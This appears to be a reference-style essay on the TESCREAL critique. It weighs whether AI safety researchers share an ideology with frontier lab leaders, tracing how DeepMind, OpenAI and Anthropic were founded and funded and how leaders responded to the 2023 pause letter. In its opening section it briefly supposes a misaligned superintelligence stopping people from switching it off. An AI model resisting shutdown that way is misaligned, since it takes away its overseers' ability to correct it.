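# Safety researchers' public opposition to the AI race, and whether they share an ideology with lab leaders

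## The claim that one ideology drives the AI race

The AI race is the competition among companies and countries to build more capable artificial intelligence first. Some of the leading companies have said openly that what they are building could cause human extinction. AI safety researchers say the same, and since 2023 many of them have publicly asked the companies to slow down or stop. Some critics argue that the companies and these researchers come out of one ideology, and that this ideology started the race. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres named the ideology TESCREAL in 2023.

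Whether they are right depends a good deal on who counts as a lab leader and who counts as a safety researcher. Lab leaders are the founders and top executives of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety researcher is someone whose main work is reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some safety researchers work at the labs, and others work at universities and nonprofits. Scientists who train models for a living do not count as safety researchers just because they warn about them. The term also excludes people like Gebru, whose field, usually called AI ethics, deals mainly with the harm that AI systems do now.

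The labs' stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while other definitions require a program that can learn to act in any environment. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. The fear behind most safety research is that someone will build a superintelligence before solving alignment. People can switch off and repair an ordinary program that misbehaves, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have reason to stop them and might be able to.

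### What Gebru and Torres argue

Their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Torres had already made the case to general readers in June 2023, in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres had spent about a decade inside the movement before turning against it.

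In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the attempt to build AGI. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), they read the writings of leading figures in the movement, followed investigative reporting on projects and money, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These methods are good for tracing who influenced whom, but they cannot show what share of a lab's staff holds a given belief.

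Each letter stands for a movement or a body of belief. The table follows the summary of the paper in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. The last column names the people the summary lists under each heading.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should re-engineer body and mind until they become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; a movement from the late 1980s | Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More |
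| Extropianism | A libertarian transhumanism in which intelligence and order expand without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 | More, Tom Morrow, Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will overtake humans, and change will become too fast to follow | The word dates from 1991 | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
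| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all | The blog LessWrong, 2009 | Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited means | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried |
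| Longtermism | Effects on the far future outweigh nearly everything happening today | Oxford, late 2010s | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk |

Much of the reason for speaking of a bundle is that the same names recur. Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, appears in four rows. Yudkowsky, who appears in three, founded LessWrong and, in 2000, the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He has since become the best-known advocate of shutting AI development down. Musk, who founded xAI, is the only head of a large AI company in the column.

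According to Jaiswal, the paper lists Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, under several of the movements in the TESCREAL acronym. As evidence, Torres wrote in Truthdig that Altman had signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later "uploading" to a computer, had put $180 million into a start-up working on longer life, and had written that galaxies are at stake in building AGI safely. Torres conceded in the same article that Altman has questioned the "branding" of longtermism. There is less evidence for Altman than for Yudkowsky, who belonged to these movements and founded some of their institutions. The thesis is best documented for people who do not run labs, even though it is about why the labs exist.

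The bundle's moral reasoning relies on very large numbers. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 digital people, or minds running in computer simulations. If that figure is right, cutting the chance of human extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^38 lives in expectation, which is about 10^28 times the number of people now alive and far more than any hospital or vaccine programme could save. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that the probabilities in such sums come from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are.

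AGI is supposed to make this future possible. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, describes the reasoning that utopia is probably out of reach without AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. The claim also rests on the fact that members of these movements helped found and fund the labs.

Gebru and Torres trace the whole bundle back to eugenics. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and they argue that eugenic attitudes persist in the movement's preoccupation with IQ and in racist statements by some of its figures. This is the paper's most serious accusation and the source of its subtitle. But it has little bearing on whether safety researchers support the race, and a reader could reject the link to eugenics and still accept the paper's account of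 why people founded AGI companies.

Gebru and Torres argue in the paper that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as "AI safety" organisations that protect humanity's future while they release unsafe products, gather power and dodge responsibility for harm already done. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, makes the same charge about the phrase "benefiting humanity". The charge rests on an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history of ideas. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and a system meant to do everything has no specific job to test it against. The example in Globaia's digest is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised for summarising papers and solving maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, when users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense.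 So when Gebru and Torres ask for safety, they mean narrow systems with a defined purpose. They think safety researchers who want to align a superintelligence are working on a system that cannot be made safe.

Opponents of the thesis sometimes leave out its qualifications. Jaiswal reports that the paper says these ideologies drive the race even though not everyone trying to build AGI subscribes to them, and that some of those people may not notice how close they are to the movement. In Truthdig, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but considers ideology equally important. Ideology seems more likely to have been that important at the start of the race than later. When DeepMind started in 2010, it had no product to sell, and investing in AGI took some unusual beliefs. Once AI makes money, profit is enough to keep companies competing.

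### Doomers and accelerationists

The obvious difficulty for the theory that one ideology drives the AI race is that the people said to share that ideology attack each other in public. Critics who hold this theory reply that the quarrel takes place inside the movement.

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, describes the two camps as doomers, who believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who believe that it will cure diseases and solve other major problems, and that people who delay it therefore cause deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the most vocal accelerationist, for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Zuckerman thought this kind of debate appeared to be behind the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in late 2023.

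In Truthdig, Torres explains the split as a disagreement about the danger of AGI among people who shared a goal. The movement wanted AGI because it expected AGI to bring utopia. As AGI seemed to get closer, some members began to fear that it would destroy its makers and prevent the utopia. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, while Andreessen put the chance of disaster very low and called developing AI a moral obligation. Torres places "moderates" between them, such as the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause.

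On this account, the camps share the same values but disagree about how likely AGI built soon is to kill everyone. Someone who wants the posthuman future will demand a halt if they think extinction is almost certain, and speed if they think it is very unlikely. This account is coherent and fits Yudkowsky and Andreessen fairly well. Torres has also applied it to whole movements. DAIR cites Torres's judgement that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", a faction that wants AI progress at full speed, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

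In Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres also points to a common history on the Extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the futurist Anders Sandberg all took part. Goertzel went on to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and try to build the technology, while Yudkowsky went on to try to stop it. Torres still described the conflict as a family dispute in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), saying that such disputes can be vicious but that the family members "share most everything else".

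Comparing lab leaders and the safety researchers known as doomers to a family allows for members who oppose each other. The two groups surely share intellectual origins, but when judging who is responsible for the AI race, it matters a great deal that some of these people are trying to end it.

### Brennan's objection

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan grants that the label is useful for naming assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on very little, but both assume things that most people outside Silicon Valley do not: that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that minds descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would find Republicans and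 Democrats much alike because both believe in voting, the right to criticise rulers and one law for everybody. An outsider needs a name for these shared beliefs, in this case "liberal democracy", to follow the argument at all.

Brennan objects that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the conversations they join. An effective altruist may accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Yet Torres tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the ideas holds the rest, and calls the whole set "profoundly dangerous".

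The peasant comparison extends further than Brennan takes it. Liberal democracy explains why both American parties contest elections, but not a tax cut that one party wanted and the other voted against. Similarly, premises that lead Andreessen to "build faster" and Yudkowsky to "shut it down" cannot by themselves explain why anyone builds. Builders must also have some other reason, such as a low estimate of the danger, a wish for money or power, or confidence that their own lab will be more careful than the next. Gebru and Torres could reply that the premises are necessary even if they are not sufficient, since nobody would have set out to build AGI without them. That is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that the ideology drives the race.

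Torres has answered complaints of this kind in a FAQ on the term, denying that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. The example given is effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare and do not care about AGI or the far future, but hardly anyone would have called them TESCREALists. The answer is less helpful for Brennan's example, the effective altruist who worries about AI but wants no posthuman future, because the Truthdig article defines the term in two ways. Early on, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle; later, it is anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. Brennan's effective altruist does not meet the first definition but could easily meet the second, since an interest in future generations or an account on LessWrong might be enough. A large part of the safety field could fall inside or outside the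 movement depending on which definition one applies.

There is also disagreement about whether the label TESCREAL applies to people who reject it. An article defending the acronym, discussed on LessWrong in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym read this*, argued that TESCREALists may reasonably dislike the word but are TESCREALists all the same. One reader replied that the word exists to accuse people of racism and eugenics, and that the article carefully documented its subjects' hopes for a posthuman future but gave no sources for the accusation. The article's argument is logically sound, since a description can be true of people who reject it, but it requires a definition of the term precise enough to exclude some people.

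### Four claims inside the thesis

The claim that safety researchers and lab leaders share an ideology can mean at least four things. Gebru and Torres do not separate these meanings in their thesis, and neither does Brennan. The distinction matters because a safety researcher's public opposition to the race can be strong evidence against the claim in one sense and no evidence against it in another.

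The origin claim is that the two groups come from the same intellectual movements and networks. Biographies, mailing lists, conference programmes and funding records can confirm or refute it. Opposition to the race is little evidence against it, because people can reject the views of a movement they came from. Torres is the best example, a former member of the same movement as Bostrom and Yudkowsky who became its most persistent critic. Even when the origin claim is true of someone, it may therefore predict very little about what that person wants now.

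The goal claim is that both groups ultimately want superintelligence and a transformed, posthuman future. The evidence for it depends on what an opponent demands, and four different demands often go under the same name. A pause stops development for a fixed time. A slowdown lets it continue at a lower speed. A shutdown stops it until someone has shown that it is safe to go on, and a permanent ban means never building superintelligence at all. Only the permanent ban conflicts with the goal, since someone who longs for a posthuman civilisation could sincerely support any of the other three as the surest way of living to see it. Torres emphasises a remark by Yudkowsky, quoted in Truthdig, about how many people a policy to prevent AGI might allow to die. As long as enough survived to rebuild, Yudkowsky wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." The remark is fair evidence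 about Yudkowsky, but not about the next person to sign a petition for a pause, who may simply want their children to grow up. Testing the goal claim requires asking opponents what they would want if alignment were solved, and many have never said.

Public opposition counts most strongly against the conduct claim, which is that both groups support the present race or take part in it. If that were true, safety researchers would mostly be helping to build frontier models, recruiting for the labs, or defending the decision to go ahead. The claim is false for a researcher who resigns, campaigns for a shutdown or publicly accuses a lab of recklessness, whatever that researcher once believed or hopes for in the distant future.

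How much this damages the TESCREAL thesis depends on the version. In 2023 Torres counted both the pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown as positions within the movement, so opposition to the race doesn't contradict that version. The later reference entry is more vulnerable, because Yudkowsky plainly denies that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible. A defender could stress the second half of Torres's formula, about keeping AGI under control, and say that "as quickly as possible" might mean waiting for decades. The formula would then cover Yudkowsky too, but it would no longer describe a race.

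Brennan notes that Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is awkward for both sides. Torres, a critic of the bundle, and its most famous doomer nearly agree on what the labs should do next year, but they still disagree about what should happen afterwards.

Public opposition can also give a wrong impression of what people do. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and according to Globaia, Musk founded xAI three months after signing the letter that asked for a pause. A lab employee can call for a slowdown while continuing to improve models. The people who speak out may also be few and unrepresentative of colleagues who keep quiet. Evidence about conduct is therefore most useful when opponents gave something up, such as a job or a friendly relationship with a lab, and when there are enough of them to support a conclusion about the field.

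The effect claim is that safety researchers' warnings speed up the race, whatever the researchers intend. Investors and generals who hear that AI will soon be powerful enough to end the world also hear that it will soon be very powerful. Such a warning can persuade careful people that they had better build AI before careless people do. The researchers' sincerity can't refute the claim, because the claim doesn't depend on their motives. The only way to settle it is to look at whether money, laws and release dates moved after the warnings, and in which direction.

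Müller and Spielkamp make the related argument that long-term risk suits AI companies because it never threatens their profits. Either the technology stays under control and business continues, or it does not and profits stop mattering. They add that safety research makes a company look responsible and draws attention away from present harm. This argument is about escaping scrutiny rather than going faster, although a company under less scrutiny may well go faster. It also fits some safety work much better than other work. A lab can fund a study of how to align a future superintelligence at little cost and may improve its reputation by doing so, whereas a campaign to make the lab stop training its next model directly threatens its business.

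## How early safety advocates helped found and fund the labs

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute now campaigns for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, but it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was trying to build superhuman AI. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile New Statesman essay, Watkins (2025) writes that the institute wanted to build a "transhuman" AI, starting with a programming language of Yudkowsky's own design. Watkins writes that Yudkowsky was at first ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, later accepted that an AI could turn out malign but thought people could align it with human values, and now believes alignment is impossible. The last claim is overstated, because Yudkowsky warns about present methods and leaves open that somebody might one day learn how to align such an AI.

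The years in between had the most influence on the labs. By the mid-2000s the institute was warning about superhuman AI, but its proposed solution was "friendly AI", a safe superintelligence that it still hoped to design itself. Yudkowsky was arguing that superhuman AI was possible and might kill everyone, and that humanity's best chance was for the right people to build it properly. The founders of three frontier labs later made much the same argument for their own companies.

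### DeepMind's first investors

The institute also brought people with these beliefs together. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who gave the institute early funding, started its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist, wanted money for DeepMind, a company that would try to build AGI, an idea that few investors took seriously. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of how the race began, describes a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse where a chessboard in the living room gave Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, something to talk about with his host. Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky had helped introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first funder.

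Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays, also invested early in DeepMind and joined its board. The founders were already aware of the danger. Shane Legg, who started the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century.

Hassabis's own warning helped bring in Elon Musk. When Musk explained a plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there and destroy them. Musk hadn't thought of that. Soon afterwards, Metz and colleagues write, he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology's creation. This is a very direct case of a warning about a technology leading to investment in it, although Hassabis was raising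 money at the time.

A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, suggests that Musk helped prompt Google to buy the company by boasting about his investment in it to Larry Page, who ran Google. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Google bought it in January 2014 for about $650 million. The review says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

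### OpenAI as the safer rival

Google now owned the leading AGI company, and Musk did not trust Page with it. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, the two argued over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had emailed Musk in May to say that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through their later litigation. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges.

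In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The newsletter presents Altman's post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming Altman and his peers for humanity's approaching end, so "more than anyone else" seems to be an exaggeration. The engineers who invented the methods behind today's models have a better claim to that description. But Altman was in a position to know why he helped start OpenAI, and his remark about DeepMind agrees with other accounts of its first investment. Yudkowsky did not want the credit, and has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked humanity's chances of survival.

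Effective altruists also helped fund OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI says its nonprofit received about $130 million in total donations, so the grant made up nearly a quarter of them. A contributor to the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls that OpenAI asked AI-risk charities for money to buy computing power and turned to a business model only after that failed.

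Open Philanthropy said when it made the grant that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than the money. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant was supposed to give Open Philanthropy a say in how OpenAI handled safety, but it is doubtful that it did. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who joined the board in 2021, voted with the majority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week.

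### Amodei and the founding of Anthropic

In 2007 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was a 24-year-old doctoral student in physics at Princeton. One night that year he told his school friend Colin Heckman about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts that AI will overtake human intelligence. Heckman remembered that Amodei was obsessed and said people had to build AI the right way or they were finished. The account comes from a New York Times profile published in November 2026 and based on interviews with more than two dozen classmates, friends, professors and collaborators. Estadão published a Portuguese translation, *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*.

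Amodei was also reading Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed whether AI might exterminate humanity, and the forums of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a Chinese commentary that likens the whole network to a cult, says Amodei gave $10,000 through GiveWell the year after he discovered it. According to friends and colleagues quoted in Estadão, rationalism and effective altruism together convinced Amodei that AI was so dangerous that only he and people who thought like him could be trusted to build it.

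Amodei declined to be interviewed, and some of the people who describe his beliefs have drifted apart from him. ifeng's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of the profile, notes that he has publicly said he is not an effective altruist but agrees with some of the movement's ideas. Even so, the origin claim is only about where he came from, and the evidence for that is very good. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) summed up the profile under a heading stating that Amodei "is a TESCREAList".

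Torres read the same book around 2006. They were appalled by Kurzweil's view that a civilisation at this stage has only a "better than even chance" of surviving, and wondered whether people should develop such technologies at all. The book then persuaded them that nobody could stop the process, and they came to embrace it, later working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres has since broken with the movement, which shows how little a person's origins determine their later views. Torres now rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, a large part of their disagreement with Amodei today.

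At OpenAI, Amodei led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei*. He also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months, according to a profile by The Information that appeared in Chinese as ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Even so, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its models up as fast as possible and delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful rivals caught up.

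Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman had fallen out personally. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

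Anthropic's early funding came from the same community. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined the company in January 2025. The origin claim therefore holds for Anthropic's founders, many of its first employees and the leaders of both early funding rounds.

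### How a warning can feed a race

Most people who hear that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity do nothing about it. A few have money or technical skill, and some of those conclude that AI is the most important thing they could work on. If they also believe that nobody can stop it from being built, they focus on who will build it. Almost everyone trusts their own judgement more than a rival's, so they start a lab that promises to be careful.

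The lab then has to stay near the front, because a careful lab with weak models can't influence how the strongest ones turn out. That takes computing power and investors, and the lab attracts both by producing impressive models. Those models show other companies what is possible, and the older labs now have one more competitor and less time. Some employees of the careful lab then decide that its leader is less careful than they had thought, and they leave to found another. Musk broke with Page over this, and Amodei with Altman. According to the subheading of the Times history, preserved in gwern.net's *'Anthropic' directory*, the people most afraid of AI decided to build it, and distrust then fuelled the competition.

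Suppose a founder thinks AI built by the existing labs carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while AI built by a new and more careful lab would carry 20%. If the new lab has a one in four chance of getting there first, founding it cuts the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. But it also makes everyone hurry, and if that adds more than 2.5 points to the risk, the founder has made things worse. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but founders are tempted to overestimate how much safer they are and to underestimate how their rivals will react.

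Anthropic argues in its defence that a new lab can also make its rivals more careful. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. In the example, this would mean lowering the other labs' 30%, and even a small reduction could justify the company's existence. The argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But a lab that avoids speeding up the race can still do little to slow its competitors. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but OpenAI set one off anyway when it released ChatGPT that November.

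OpenAI anticipated a race in its 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In 2021, some of OpenAI's safety-conscious employees left to found such a project, Anthropic, and the two companies became rivals.

### Whether profit would have been enough

The obvious alternative explanation is that companies would have raced to build AI even if nobody had heard of Yudkowsky, because it is useful and people pay for useful things. Companies were already very interested before OpenAI existed. In December 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for a three-person company that Geoffrey Hinton had set up with two students, and Google won with $44 million. The bidders were attracted by a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better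 than earlier programs, not motivated by fear of extinction.

The chips were getting cheaper too, so sooner or later someone would have trained a large language model out of curiosity. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that graphics processors' computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would have cost about $1.25 million in 2025, even with no other improvement.

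Lab leaders also had ordinary business motives by 2022. On 1 October of that year, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, ideally before the start-up Stability released a similar one. In the email, which Willison reproduces in *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”*, he said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

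But "sooner or later" could mean a wide range of dates. The labs' funding history fits the view that belief mattered most at the start of the race.

| Year | Lab | Sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | £1.4 million | Thiel's investment firm |
| 2014 | DeepMind | About $650 million, as a purchase | Google |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
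| 2019 | OpenAI | $1 billion | Microsoft |
| 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million | Round led by Tallinn |
| 2022 | Anthropic | $580 million | Round led by Bankman-Fried |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |

At each lab, people in or close to the movement put in money early, and a large technology company followed with much more. The companies would surely have spent heavily on AI anyway, but it is less clear that they would have spent the money on AGI, since in the early 2010s they wanted better speech recognition, photo search and advertising.

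The history of language models is harder still to explain by profit alone. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and Google had far more money and chips than OpenAI. Yet Amodei's team at OpenAI asked for all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. The result was ten times larger than any comparable model. When GPT-3 became available in June 2020, DeepMind put more people and computing power into language models. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already brought DeepMind a memo arguing for the approach. Google did train very large models over the next two years, but its leaders refused to pool the company's computing power behind one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese companies also waited until ChatGPT to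 invest on a large scale.

For more than two years after GPT-3 showed what scaling could do, most companies that wanted profit did not rush to follow. This is fairly good evidence that Amodei's group made the race start earlier, perhaps by a few years, but weaker evidence that they caused it. Alec Radford's first GPT model was not a safety project, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, its co-founder, also wanted to build bigger models. In the LessWrong discussion *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, one participant argues that market forces would have produced AGI eventually, so the only choice was whether it came with or without a warning. This argument overlooks timing, and a few extra years matter a great deal to people who think alignment is unsolved and needs time.

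Much of this evidence also concerns what safety researchers built rather than what they said. Amodei's team sped up AI by training GPT-3 and by publishing "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors developed training on human feedback as a way of aligning AI, and it became one of the techniques that made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. This work would have had the same effect if the researchers had never mentioned extinction. It is stronger evidence against the conduct of particular researchers before 2023 than for the effect claim, which is about warnings.

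The best evidence that the warnings themselves helped the labs comes from a few decisions around DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when Yudkowsky or Hassabis could still tell a rich person something new about AI. After ChatGPT came out, investors could try the product themselves. A public warning in 2023 could still have persuaded some of them that AI was powerful, but far fewer needed persuading.

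## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The first large public protest against the race came less than four months after ChatGPT's release. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had founded it with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who later led Anthropic's first funding round. So the origin claim holds for the institute, which came out of the same circle as the labs it asked to pause.

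### What the institute asked for

The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors overseeing them. The rules were to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

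The letter argued for a pause mainly on the ground that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. It argued that unelected technology executives should not be making these decisions. OpenAI had written that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power, and the institute replied that "that point is now."

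The pause would have let companies keep selling ChatGPT and GPT-4, and let anyone keep training smaller models. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said the demand affected only "a very small pool of actors". Nobody had a test for whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in.

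The letter also goes further than a six-month pause, saying that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Because this condition has no end date, it is closer to a shutdown than a pause. Neither demand rules out superintelligence later, and the letter envisions "a flourishing future with AI". However, one footnote is hard to reconcile with a posthuman programme. It lists human cloning, human germline modification (changing genes that children inherit), risky virus research and eugenics as examples of dangerous technologies that society has paused. Germline modification is one of the main ways transhumanists hope to improve people, so a convinced transhumanist is unlikely to have chosen it to show that stopping a technology can be wise.

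### Who signed and who refused

The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, up from the more than 1,100 that Kahn (2023) counted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* when the letter reached the press on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the neural network research behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised on the draft and signed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also signed, and explained his decision in interviews listed in CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

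The early list of signatories was unreliable. Somebody shared the letter before its planned release, and pranksters added names, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then started to verify signatures.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis did not sign the letter. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that he agreed with parts of it but that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. If so, a six-month pause would have done OpenAI little harm and held back the rivals trying to catch up with it. If Altman had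 been purely selfish, he might well have signed, unless he expected the pause to last longer than six months.

Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby why he objected to a pause, in passages of *The Infinity Machine* that the LessWrong user williamkiely reproduced. He said a moratorium would bind only the people who signed it, but the whole world would have to stop, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he argued, a teenager with a home computer could by the end do what takes a data centre today. The few leading labs, whose heads at least know one another, would then face any number of unknown competitors.

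The second argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than a six-month one. At the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated in 2022, chips would provide about 15% more computing power per dollar after six months and sixteen times as much after ten years. The first argument is harder to dismiss, because the institute asked for a pause that included all key actors but had no way to bring one about.

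On a podcast that October, Amodei said he had some sympathy with people who found the technology frightening, but that simply stopping, whether indefinitely or for a set period, didn't make much sense to him. None of the three defended the race itself. The institute even believed that the labs wanted to pause but were afraid to do so alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little, so a missing signature is poor evidence that someone supports the race.

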